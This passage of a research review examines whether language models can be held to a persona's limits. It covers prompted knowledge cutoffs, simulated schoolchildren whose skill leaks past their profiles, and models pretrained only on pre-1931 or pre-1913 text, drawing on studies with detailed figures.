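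One mistake spoils a whole list, so these figures make the model look worse than it was. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two orderings agree, is

(pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.87 on lists of twenty, which means that it had about 94 percent of the pairs in the right order.

Selecting items was harder than ordering them. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked models to pick the US presidents born in Ohio or Virginia from a shuffled list and then sort them by date. GPT-4.1 never picked the right group in 100 attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so twice without extended reasoning and 98 times with it, and GPT-5 at medium reasoning did so every time. A prompted cutoff also requires selection, but by date instead of birthplace. A poor grasp of dates may therefore explain some leaks from older models, but it is a weak explanation for leaks from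 current reasoning models.

These tests are also easier than writing because they list the items to judge. A model writing a letter from 1600 has to identify each fact as it comes up, and rare misjudgments add up over a letter as slips do over a forty-step calculation.

### Why later facts get out

Gao and colleagues suggest that much training text is undated and that developers rarely train models to follow prompts that set a knowledge cutoff. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such prompts fail because models can't reliably judge whether their own knowledge is valid for a given date. The paper proposes checking claims with a separate program and basing the answer only on those that pass.

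In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) found some support for this inside a model. They had models play 100 historical figures and asked about US presidents who took office after the figure's death. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer only 18.7 percent of the time, and it often answered anyway after declining. In one reply, Marie Curie doesn't know who the 46th president was, so she asks her husband, who tells her it's Joe Biden.

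A probe of Llama's internal activity could tell almost perfectly whether a person was dead if the prompt only mentioned them, but its accuracy fell to about 85 percent when the model played that person. The probe also did worse for years close to the death. This suggests that the model poorly represented the date after which the character should not have answered. However, the prompt never said that the character's knowledge ended at death, so some answers about later events may reflect a reasonable reading of the instruction.

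Another proposed cause is that training penalizes a character's honest "I don't know". When a simulated person couldn't know the answer, that reply correctly predicts what they would say, but training that rewards correct answers gives it no credit. The model may instead learn to write every character as if they had all of the model's knowledge.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, support part of this explanation. They point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting uncertainty, so a model that is 20 percent sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. The incentive is stronger when the model plays a character who shouldn't know the answer, because the model may be 95 percent sure of the later fact and would give up an average of 0.95 points by staying in character. But they were writing about what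 models themselves don't know, not what a character doesn't know. A direct test would train two copies of a model, penalizing only one for admitting uncertainty, and compare the characters they play.

Zhang's results suggest that the penalty explains only part of the leakage. Open-weight models leaked 82 and 87 points when they played the character, and 76 and 81 points when they wrote the same line as the scene's author. Zhang attributes this to fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what the characters failed to notice, so models have had a lot of practice continuing scenes with all the facts in view. Stories also tend to mention a hidden object because someone is going to find it, so a model trained on them could learn that hidden facts help predict what a character will say next.

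### What a prompted cutoff can limit

These results support the assumption that later facts get past the instruction. An explicit cutoff can keep most obvious anachronisms out of a letter, but it doesn't set a limit on what the letter can accomplish. A user who wants help will seldom name the later fact. Someone who asks a simulated merchant to divide 80 ducats doesn't mention Pascal, so the question resembles the one about the Tokyo Olympics. The answer 55 may get past the cutoff the same way 2021 did.

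None of these studies tested such a question with a cutoff of 1600. A longer gap between the cutoff and the later fact might help. In Asai and colleagues' test of named events, Llama's success rate when answering directly rose from 67.3 percent with a cutoff in the year of the event to 74.9 percent with a cutoff nine years earlier. But this result may not apply to counting equally likely cases, because that is a method rather than an event, and nothing in it shows when people adopted it.

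Han and colleagues measured a 4.5 percent leak rate for GPT-5.5 on modern concepts. At that rate, a user who asks 50 questions has a 90 percent chance of getting at least one leak, if the leaks are independent.

Reasoning makes the developer's choice harder. A model may need it to work out what people expected before the later event, but reasoning also helps models recall facts, so it may bring back what the instruction was supposed to hide. Hiding the reasoning from the user would have concealed the El Salvador leak, but the forecasts would have been just as accurate.

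For this reason, Li, Wang and colleagues recommend looking for leaks in a model's performance instead of in its written reasoning. They could do this because they had two groups of similarly difficult questions, and the models had probably read about the outcomes of only one group. For a simulated author of 1600, the equivalent test would compare problems solved since then with equally difficult problems that remain unsolved, but the difficulty of an unsolved problem is hard to judge.

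## Whether an instruction can hold back competence

A prompted cutoff specifies a date, but an instruction to write as a ten-year-old sets a vaguer limit, because it concerns how well a child reads, calculates and draws conclusions. The model also needs these abilities to understand the prompt. Researchers can, however, compare the results with those of real children.

### A reading test with the text supplied

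*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. In a 45-minute school session, the pupils chose one text from each pair shown on a screen and answered questions about it. They gave 71,789 answers to 750 questions on 156 texts. The questions were multiple-choice, true-or-false or sets of checkboxes, so a program could mark them.

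Balog and Bakken split the pupils by class into two halves and used one half as the standard. That half answered 68.7 percent of the questions correctly and the other half 66.1 percent, which gives an idea of how much two ordinary groups of children differ. Each model received a text, a question and an instruction to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader who might not always be right. The models scored between 95.6 percent (Mixtral 8x22B) and 98.5 percent (Gemini 3.7 Flash). Writing the instruction in Norwegian instead of English changed the scores of the two models tested this way by less than a percentage point.

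The models also failed to reproduce the differences between children. For every real pupil in the standard half, Balog and Bakken created a simulated one who answered the same questions. They compared the two sets of scores using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The divergence between the two halves of real pupils was 0.006. Between the simulated and real pupils, it was 0.634 to 0.773, because nearly all the simulated pupils had almost perfect scores. Random guessing got only 37.8 percent of the questions right, but its scores were closer to the children's, with a divergence of 0.518.

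Since the test supplies the text, this is fairly clean evidence of leaked skill. Knowledge may account for some of the gap of 27 to 30 points, since a model knows more words than a child and can sometimes guess an answer without reading. The leaked skill is mostly careful, reliable reading rather than sophisticated reasoning. Of the 750 questions, 668 require finding something in one part of the text or in a few places, and only 82 require connecting distant passages or judging the text. The children missed many of the simpler questions.

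Some of the children's mistakes also had little to do with ability. Balog and Bakken mention test anxiety, tiredness and lack of interest. The children scored 68.7 percent on a school day, and a child who badly wanted the right answer might do better. Using that score as a capability bound therefore sets the bound below what a real ten-year-old could achieve.

### A limit on what the model remembers

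The obvious remedy is to tell the model to simulate a weaker reader. Balog and Bakken told two models to act as below-average readers who get about two questions in three right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 7.3 points of the real average. Llama 3.3 70B was still 27.7 points away, compared with 27.9 under the original prompt, so the instruction had almost no effect on it.

Balog and Bakken's remedy limits the information that reaches the model. In the first version, the model reads the text and writes down at most four facts from it, without seeing any question. A program then deletes the text. In a separate step, the model gets only those facts and a question, and answers as a fifth-grader would. Balog and Bakken chose four because psychologists estimate that an adult can hold about four items in working memory, and a ten-year-old no more than that. In the second version, the model sees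 the question first and picks at most two relevant facts, like a pupil who scans the page for an answer.

One question asks what color of underwear to wear in Brazil on New Year's Eve to wish for love, with yellow, red and green as the options. If the color isn't among the four facts, the model has to guess. (It may guess red, of course, which shows that deleting the text doesn't delete everything the model can use.)

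| Model | Score with plain prompt (percent) | Gap from pupils, plain prompt (points) | Gap, four facts | Gap, two facts picked for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6 | 27.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95.6 | 26.9 | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8 | 27.1 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2 | 28.5 | 3.1 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5 | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.1 |

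The limit of four facts removed more than half of the gap for every model and nearly all of it for two models. The limit of two facts is stricter but removed less than five points, because a skilled reader who has seen the question usually picks the right two. So the remedy works by keeping information from the model, and it mostly fails when the model can use its skill to choose what to keep. When the model had not seen the question, choosing well among the facts mattered little. In another test, a program randomly kept four of twelve facts the model had written, and the results were about as close to the children's.

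The simulated pupils with realistic average scores were often wrong on questions a child would have got right. Balog and Bakken measured how closely question difficulty for the simulated pupils matched question difficulty for real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The two halves of the real pupils, compared with each other, reached 0.895. The models reached between 0.224 and 0.377 with four facts, and between 0.285 and 0.455 with two. Random guessing reached 0.409, presumably because a guesser, like a child, does worst on checkbox questions, where every box has to be right.

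For Llama, the four-fact limit left a gap of 2.0 points on questions about finding information and 16.7 points on the 82 questions that call for connecting or judging. A memory limit might do even less on a problem that is all reasoning, such as the interrupted game. The problem consists of about four facts: the players have equal chances, the first to five wins takes 80 ducats, the score is 3 to 2, and play has stopped. A model limited to these facts can still list the 16 continuations.

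### Simulated pupils in conversation

A simulated child has many more chances to say too much in a conversation than on a test sheet. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations, with 3,339 pupil utterances, in which teachers practiced on simulated pupils. The model received a detailed profile of what each pupil could and could not do. Raphael, a third-grader, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so he gets 351 for 325 minus 74 instead of 251. When a teacher asked how many of 325 apples would be left after taking away 30, the simulated pupil gave the correct answer, 295, instead of the 315 that Raphael's method produces.

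Human annotators had already marked the utterances that broke a profile. Xu and colleagues sorted these violations by type, mostly with a panel of four language models.

| Task | Violations | Knowledge leakage (percent) | Metacognition leakage (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, grade 1 | 181 | 36.5 | 7.7 |
| Subtraction, grade 3 | 251 | 66.9 | 12.4 |
| Identifying a substance, grade 5 | 56 | 55.4 | 10.7 |

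Metacognition leakage means the pupil notices or learns something the profile rules out, as when Raphael remarks that he went wrong by subtracting the smaller digit each time. The remaining violations include cases where the pupil was too weak, such as when the pupil fails at a sum that should be within their ability according to the profile. In the addition task, more than half of the violations were of these other kinds.

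Xu and colleagues chose only transcripts that contained at least one violation, so the 488 violations in 3,339 utterances can't be used to estimate how often simulated pupils leak. The mix of violation types also depends on what the teachers asked. The study counts problem-solving procedures as "knowledge leakage", so the high percentages for that type are not evidence that facts leak more than skill. For example, the pupil who answered 295 revealed no fact that a third-grader couldn't have heard, but subtracted correctly, which requires both a method and the skill to apply it.

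Xu and colleagues then took the cases of excessive competence from the subtraction and science tasks and gave models the same teacher's question again. GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played both pupils, broke the profile in 61.7 percent of subtraction trials when it received the question alone. The rate was 90.0 percent when the prompt also contained the earlier conversation as a block of text, 88.3 percent when the conversation came as separate turns, and 70.0 percent when the model rewrote the pupil's side of the conversation from scratch. In the science task, the rates were 21.6, 47.1, 37.3 and 33.3 percent, in the same order.

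Tests that use isolated questions therefore probably understate the leak. One likely reason is that the model conditions its answer on the earlier conversation as well as the profile. An average transcript contained almost four violations, so the replayed conversation may already have shown a Raphael who could subtract, and the model would then continue as that Raphael rather than the one in the profile. The lower rate in rewritten conversations fits this explanation, though Xu and colleagues did not test it.

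More reasoning did not clearly help. Compared with no reasoning, high reasoning effort made GPT-5.5 break the profile slightly less often when it saw a single question, but more often in all three conversation formats. These differences are hard to rely on because language models judged the answers, and human reviewers accepted 81 percent of the verdicts in about 200 cases where at least three of the four judges agreed.

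### Simulated children who get better with age

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one of two tasks, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent asks the child where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they don't separate what Maxi believes from what they know. Most children of four and a half correctly say the cupboard.

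In general, the older the simulated child, the more often the models answered correctly and the longer the child's sentences became. Some simulated one-year-olds produced only pieces of words, such as "Cup-cup! Choco!" The models therefore performed below their ability. Their accuracy at each age was less convincing than the trend, since GPT-4 usually answered the chocolate task correctly even when simulating a one-year-old. Milička and colleagues also compared the models with published findings instead of testing children themselves, and left irrelevant answers out of the accuracy figures.

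In one reply, a model trying to fail gave the right answer by mistake. Playing a two-year-old, it answered "Cupboard!" and added a note that a child of two doesn't understand other people's beliefs and would therefore name the place where the chocolate was last left, which it took to be the cupboard. The model described the child's limitation accurately but lost track of where the chocolate was.

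Both studies can be right if a model must learn how children fail before it can fail in the same way. Psychologists have written about the Maxi task for decades and reported the age at which children start to pass it. But nobody had published which of 750 questions Norwegian fifth-graders get wrong. If this explanation is correct, competence will be easiest to hold back on famous tests and hardest on the new problems for which someone might want a simulated author's help.

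### Whether stronger models leak less

Balog and Bakken conclude that greater capability makes a simulation less realistic, whereas Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally broke the pupil's profile less often. The disagreement matters for anyone planning to rely on a bound. If the trend Xu and colleagues found holds, the problem would go away by itself as models become more capable.

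The evidence on both sides is weaker than it sounds. On the reading test, GPT-5.4 scored only 1.6 points higher than GPT-4o-mini, and all six models were so close to perfect that there was little room for differences. The four-fact limit gives a better comparison, and there the stronger model in each of the OpenAI and Google pairs was further from the children, by 3.3 and 6.0 points. The conversation study repeated only cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, which makes the other models look better by comparison. Suppose two models each leak on a different fifth of all questions. If a researcher keeps only the questions on which the first one leaked, the second will look perfect, though it leaks just as often. This selection doesn't explain differences among the other models, such as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5.

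The instructions probably explain more of the conflict. Raphael's profile spelled out his wrong method digit by digit, so a model that follows instructions well can carry it out. "A typical 10-11 year old" describes no method, so the model has to infer which questions such a child would miss. Zhang's role-playing scenes provide some support, because understanding speech in a foreign language is a skill, and Zhang varied how explicitly the scene ruled it out. Gemma 4 31B used the foreign speech at a rate 45.7 percentage points above the rate for guesses when the scene only listed the languages a character spoke, but 3.1 points above it when the scene stated that the character had not understood.

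Zhang's results also suggest that leakage rises and then falls as models improve. In the Qwen3.5 family, the leak rose from 13.9 points in a model with 0.8 billion weights to 82.7 in one with 9 billion, presumably because the smallest model often couldn't use the foreign sentence at all. Most of the leading proprietary models rarely leaked the speech, though all of them could translate it. A model has to be fairly capable to leak a skill and even more capable to hold it back on request. On this reading, better models will leak less where a developer can specify the limit exactly, but may not when the instruction is to simulate a "typical" child or merchant. A direct test would compare how the same models respond to a vague and an exact description of the same pupil.

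Choosing a weaker model whose own ability matches the child's does not easily solve the problem either, because its mistakes are not necessarily the ones a child would make. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) cites earlier work in which strong models outperformed average students unless they had guidance, while weaker ones matched students only by coincidence.

### The competence paradox

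In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this problem the competence paradox. Developers train a model to be as capable as possible, and users then ask it to be partly ignorant. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so an expert's habits continue to shape its answers when it plays a beginner.

Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a simulated student. The student has to make the specified mistake on every problem where it applies. The mistakes have to follow from the student's stated limits and stay the same when the wording changes or the conversation goes on. On everything else, the student has to perform at the expected level, without taking an expert's shortcuts or failing at random. Raphael would meet the first requirement by answering 315 to the question about apples, and the third by still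 getting 18 minus 9 right. Yuan and colleagues also want developers to declare how fully they have specified a student's limits, on a scale that runs from no specification to limits fitted to records of real learners. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

A teacher can't unlearn subtraction, but can easily write 351 as Raphael would by keeping Raphael's rule in mind at each step. So a model's inability to unlearn what it knows can't fully explain its failure to answer as Raphael would. The explanation must also cover why the model so often stops following the rule.

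Instructions may fail to hold back competence partly because models treat any correction as a request for the right answer. Do and colleagues compared three kinds of teacher feedback on a simulated pupil's mistake. Relevant feedback addressed the misconception behind the mistake, irrelevant feedback addressed a different one, and the third kind said only that the answer was wrong. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer 91 percent of the time after relevant feedback, 89 percent after irrelevant feedback and 73 percent after being told only that it was wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 96, 94 and 93 percent. In one case, a Qwen model given irrelevant feedback justified its new answer with a rule that appeared only in the relevant feedback, so it must have supplied the rule itself.

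Do and colleagues had no real pupils for comparison, and some children do find their mistake when a teacher says only that there is one. But a child with a real misconception should gain more from having it explained than from an explanation of something else, and the models hardly did. The models that were better at solving problems showed the least difference between the two. Several of them could coherently explain the pupil's wrong reasoning beforehand but still abandoned it at the first correction. The prompt had given these models the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception, so they again had no exact rule to follow.

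Training after pretraining may also make competence harder to hold back. Milička and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was too accurate when simulating a small child because OpenAI had tuned it to give answers that people rate highly. They recommend using the model from before that tuning, but they couldn't test the idea because OpenAI had not released that version.

Models also seem to work from a caricature of weak performance. *SWIM* (2026) compares simulated student essays with real ones at different levels of proficiency. When a prompt asked Claude for weak writing, the essays had about the right number of grammatical errors overall, but too many were misspellings and wrong capitals, and the sentences were much simpler than those of real weak writers. Models trained on student essays produced realistic sentence structure, but they made 84 percent fewer grammatical errors than real students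 at low proficiency and only 5 percent fewer at high proficiency.

### Simulators trained on real students

Training on the right examples helps considerably. Do and colleagues trained small models on conversations in which a pupil gives up a mistake only after relevant feedback. They scored each model by its rate of correct answers after relevant feedback, minus its average rate after the other two kinds of feedback. Llama 3.3 70B had scored 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73)/2 = 0.10 without this training. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.555 on arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a set with finer distinctions between misconceptions.

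Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, built a separate simulator for each of 60 real people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 math students. They first trained a small model, also Qwen3-4B, on records from many people in the same field, then trained a copy on each person's own records. In chess, the simulators correctly predicted a player's next move 51.5 percent of the time. The figure was 23.2 percent for GPT-5.4 with the player's recent history in its prompt, and 45.4 percent for Maia2, a program built to predict moves from a player's rating.

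The simulators' advantage over GPT-5.4 was smaller in math and English. In math, they chose the student's own answer from four options 63.8 percent of the time, against 61.2 percent for GPT-5.4, though this measure also credits a model for questions that both it and the student answered correctly. In English, the simulators scored 0.562 for matching a learner's typical errors, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.514. Each chess player contributed 1,000 training records, each math student 153 and each learner of English only 73. So even a small set of records, added to the shared training, can bring a simulation closer to a person than a description does, but much about each person remains unpredicted. Such records exist for living students but not for a merchant of 1600.

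### A real limit or a performance of one

Milička and colleagues argue that a model simulates a persona's imperfections too, so asking it to simulate a human expert would not produce superhuman results, even if the model understood the world better than any human. If they are right, capability bounds would work. Their experiment shows that a model can leave ability unused, but a bound also requires that the ability stay unused when a user tries to elicit it.

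In their crudest comparison, Balog and Bakken took a model's nearly perfect answers to the reading test and had a program turn correct ones into wrong ones at random until the average matched the children's. For Llama, this meant spoiling about 29 percent of its correct answers ((0.966 − 0.687)/0.966). The spread of scores then came about as close to the real pupils' as it did under the four-fact limit, with a divergence of 0.102 compared with 0.093. The result simulates a fifth-grade class well in average and spread, but the wrong answers had almost no connection with what children find hard, and the model kept all its ability. If the model always answers a true-or-false question correctly and the program has a 29 percent chance of spoiling each answer independently, a user who asks nine times will get a correct majority 91 percent of the time.

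A realistic error rate is therefore not evidence of a real limit. The four-fact limit is better because asking again doesn't recover a sentence that the program has deleted. But it still depends on the user having no other way to recover deleted sentences. For example, someone who can restart the whole procedure will get a different set of four facts on some runs and can combine the sets.

A model that reproduced the way a person thinks would also reproduce the person's limits. The little evidence on whether models can do this is discouraging. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, built a test from the papers of 217 AI researchers. A model reads a researcher's earlier papers and has to reason about a new topic as that person would, and another model rates the match from 1 to 5. On whether the reasoning started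 from the researcher's usual premises, Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 without any papers, 3.02 with the researcher's earlier papers and 2.74 with someone else's. It scored 3.55 with the researcher's papers on the new topic itself. The model hardly benefited from seeing how the researcher had reasoned about other topics, and improved only when it saw what they had written on the same one. Beliefs seem equally hard to change. Even the most thorough role-play training that Sturgeon and colleagues tried shifted their probe's reading of a character's false beliefs by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 for false to 1 for true.

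Yang and colleagues' chess simulators come closest to having limits of their own. The small model underneath could not reliably produce legal chess moves before training, so it had no hidden chess skill to suppress. But because the simulators were meant to help train tutors, a fifth of the training examples in each batch showed a mistake, a tutor's comment and the correct move, which a chess engine had chosen. After a comment, the trained simulators switched to the correct move 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.9 percent for GPT-5.4.

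In one position, a real player had pushed a pawn and thrown away a win. The tutor's comment asked whether a queen check from the queenside would be stronger, without naming a square, and the simulator of that player found the engine's best move. Nobody recorded what the player would have done with the same hint, so the 90.7 percent measures only how often the simulators reached the right answer. A user could get good chess from a simulated weak player by continuing to ask leading questions. To prevent this, a developer would have to leave the corrected moves out of the training data, along with any other text that teaches better chess than the player knows.

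## What remains when later facts were never learned

Developers can exclude much of what a historical author couldn't have known by filtering a model's training texts by date, but they can't easily exclude everything that a particular chess player never learned. A historical-only model is a language model pretrained, as far as filtering allows, only on text from before a chosen year. It doesn't need to be told to ignore the Covid-19 pandemic, because the pandemic isn't in its training text.

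These models can help show whether skill depends on knowledge. If one of them reasons about as well as a modern model, then removing later facts does little to stop a skill leak. If it reasons worse, some of the modern model's apparent skill may come from later texts. And if it can rediscover what people found out after its cutoff, then the cutoff doesn't reliably limit its knowledge either.

### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

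In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that was then the largest historical-only model they knew of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin on modern web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

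The twin did better on standard tests on average, even after Levine and colleagues dropped questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. But talkie scored close to the twin on language understanding and numeracy. The gap was wider on tests of knowledge, and it roughly halved when they dropped those questions.

The numeracy result supports the view that a skill leak can survive the removal of later facts. A model can apparently handle numbers about as well as a modern model of its size without learning from anything written after 1930. However, both models are small, and two weak models can score similarly on easy arithmetic but differ on harder problems, so the result doesn't show how a historical-only model would do on a forty-step calculation.

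Levine and colleagues also checked that the later decades were really missing. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a New York Times feature and calculated how improbable talkie found each one:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes

A 50-byte description to which the model assigns a probability of 1 in 2^60 has a surprisal of 1.2 bits per byte. Surprisal rose for descriptions of events after 1930, especially events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

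In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Prediction loss began to rise near each model's cutoff for the models trained only on historical text. It stayed roughly flat for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data covered all the periods.

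### Programming without computers

Researchers can also use a model that has never read about digital computers to test whether skill can make up for missing knowledge. Levine and colleagues gave a standard set of Python programming exercises to a series of historical-only models and to modern models of matching design. Each prompt included a few working programs as examples. A model got credit for an exercise if it succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. This is generous, because a model with a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once 87 percent of the time.

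The historical-only models did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on web text that included code. Their few correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so "a" becomes "f" and "x" wraps around to "c". The model had to write the program that decodes it. It repeated the encoding line and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

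Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. If so, the model applied an idea that was well known before 1930 to a notation it had never seen. But a model that mostly copied its examples with small random changes would also produce a minus sign now and then in 100 attempts, so this one success is weak evidence of that understanding.

The examples supplied some of the notation, and the exercises need no facts about the twentieth century, yet the historical-only models still solved very little. They mainly lacked method and practice, which had disappeared from the training text along with the facts. Removing later text can therefore remove later skill too, at least where that skill consists of methods people invented after the cutoff. Scores rose slowly but steadily as the models got larger, so a much larger one might learn more from the same examples.

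The equivalent test for the merchant of 1600 would be to show a model the correct division of the stake at several scores, then ask for the division at a new one. Someone who had never heard of counting cases might work out the rule from the pattern. Nobody seems to have tried this with a historical-only model.

### Later facts that still got in

Filtering by date can let later facts through. In an exchange that Levine and colleagues published, talkie names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists three New Deal laws. (They attribute this knowledge to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in another.) The answer dates two of the laws to 1935, but Congress passed both in 1933, so leaked knowledge can be inaccurate. The larger model had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

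Later facts can enter through modern documents with wrong catalog dates, or through old books with new introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a different mistake. A library catalog may date a journal by the year it began, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the filter if the series was older.

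Luo and colleagues measured leakage by describing 1,744 events to each model and asking for the year and an explanation. The version of talkie trained for conversation gave the right year and some other correct detail for 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff. TypewriterLM did so for 6.2 percent at best. No model did so for more than 0.1 percent of the events after its cutoff.

These low figures partly reflect poor recall, since a model that retains little of its training text will also retain little of what leaked into it. A rough correction uses a more lenient score that ignores the year, on which talkie got 53.3 percent of the earlier events right and 0.9 percent of the later ones. If it recalls leaked events as well as permitted ones, about 1.7 percent of the later events were effectively in its training text (0.9/53.3). The same calculation gives about 3 percent for TypewriterLM.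 Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which would make the true shares smaller.

Careful checking helps but still lets some later text through. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, built a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and searched it for words such as "Gestapo" and for later dates. A later date alone was poor evidence that a text was written after 1918. A document from 1908 mentioned a loan running until 1968, a comic story from 1905 was set in 1953, and a scanning error had turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia. The catalog also did not flag 13 scans from lending collections that hold modern editions. After all the filtering, Kocur still found 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s.

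These checks would probably miss a reasoning method, as would searching a finished letter for words that came into use later. A misdated modern textbook that teaches students to count equally likely cases, using examples with dice and ducats, might contain nothing that reveals its real date. A model trained on it could then use the method and still pass every test for knowledge of later events.

### Period, size and bad scans

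Historical-only models also differ from modern ones in the quality of their training text. Every text from before 1931 had to be transcribed from a physical page, usually by character-recognition software. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on machine transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

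So part of talkie's disadvantage has nothing to do with its 1930 cutoff. Its twin learned from text that was digital from the start. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans and a different mix of subjects explain some of the remaining gap. Someone could test the effect of the scans by training a third model on modern web pages with the scanning errors of old books added. If it scored as low as talkie on questions that don't depend on the period, the scanning errors would be the cause.

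Better scanning software could reintroduce knowledge leakage. Levine and colleagues found that modern systems, which use a language model to read the page, are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts into the transcription. The team is therefore building its own transcription system for old texts. Some pages may be impossible to correct, since Kocur could not fix 45 percent of a sample of Polish passages.

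The supply of old text also limits how large these models can usefully be. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. By that rule, talkie has exactly enough for its size, while TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens come to only 7.5 per parameter. Luo and colleagues made up for this by training on the text about two and a half times. In a direct comparison using much smaller models, Kocur found that adding parameters helped about twice as much as a second pass over the same text.

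Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. They planned to release an intermediate model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In mid-September, their page still described the model as planned, and it does not seem to have appeared since.

Training only on period text is much less promising for an author of 1600. Kocur notes that a million words would support a model of only about 100,000 parameters, which is 130,000 times smaller than talkie. More than a million words survive from before 1600, but far fewer than from before 1931. A model trained only on the pre-1600 text would probably be very weak, and its limits would come from its size rather than from anything a merchant of the time lacked.

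The tests themselves can make historical models look less able than they are. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short everyday scene. They first kept only scenes about old subjects such as cooking and fishing, which barely changed the scores. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite scenes in period prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models including GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model by the developer Michael Hla, and two modern models, GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B.

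| Model | Timeless scenes in modern prose | Timeless scenes in period prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie shrank from 15 points to less than 2. The rewriting may have made some questions easier or harder, but that alone wouldn't raise the older models' scores while lowering the modern ones'. Much of the apparent gap in common sense seems to have come from differences in familiarity with the prose. This also means that a modern model's ability depends partly on the style of the text it is given, so prompting one to write as a merchant could affect how well it reasons.

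### Recognizing the past and writing it

On questions drawn from the period, the historical model outperforms its twin. In the Chronologic test, Underwood and colleagues measured the probability that each openly available model assigned to an authentic answer from a period text, and compared it with the probabilities of wrong or modern-sounding answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model assigned the highest probability to an authentic answer.

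| Model | Missing text | Short compositions | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie, trained for conversation | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

The comparison with the twin is useful because the two models have the same size and design. Bad scans put talkie at a disadvantage, but it still leads its twin by 10 to 21 points. Qwen 2.5 72B has more than five times as many parameters and does worse than both on the first two kinds of question. With at most seven wrong answers to choose from, guessing would score at least 12.5 percent, so Qwen must often have been biased toward the wrong answers, presumably because some of them sounded modern.

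However, talkie's training data may include some of the answers. Underwood and colleagues took many of their texts from a large collection of scanned books in Harvard's library, and Levine and colleagues credit the same project as a source they built on. Underwood and colleagues tested for memorization by asking four modern models to fill in obscure names from 16 of the books, and none got a single one right in 240 attempts, but they did not test talkie. Repeating the check with talkie would show how much of its lead comes from having trained on the books.

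When models had to write their own answers, the historical-only ones could not compete with the leading commercial models. The commercial models are much larger and have had far more training in following instructions, so the result doesn't show that training on modern text helps a model write like a Victorian. In a 2025 study of period prose, Underwood and colleagues found that people could tell real historical passages from imitations when they saw the two side by side, but not necessarily when they rated one passage at a time. They tentatively concluded that only pretraining on period prose might make a simulation of the past reliable. In Chronologic, such pretraining helped models recognize what a person of the time would have written, but it has not been enough for models of their present size to write it.

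### What a modern judge adds

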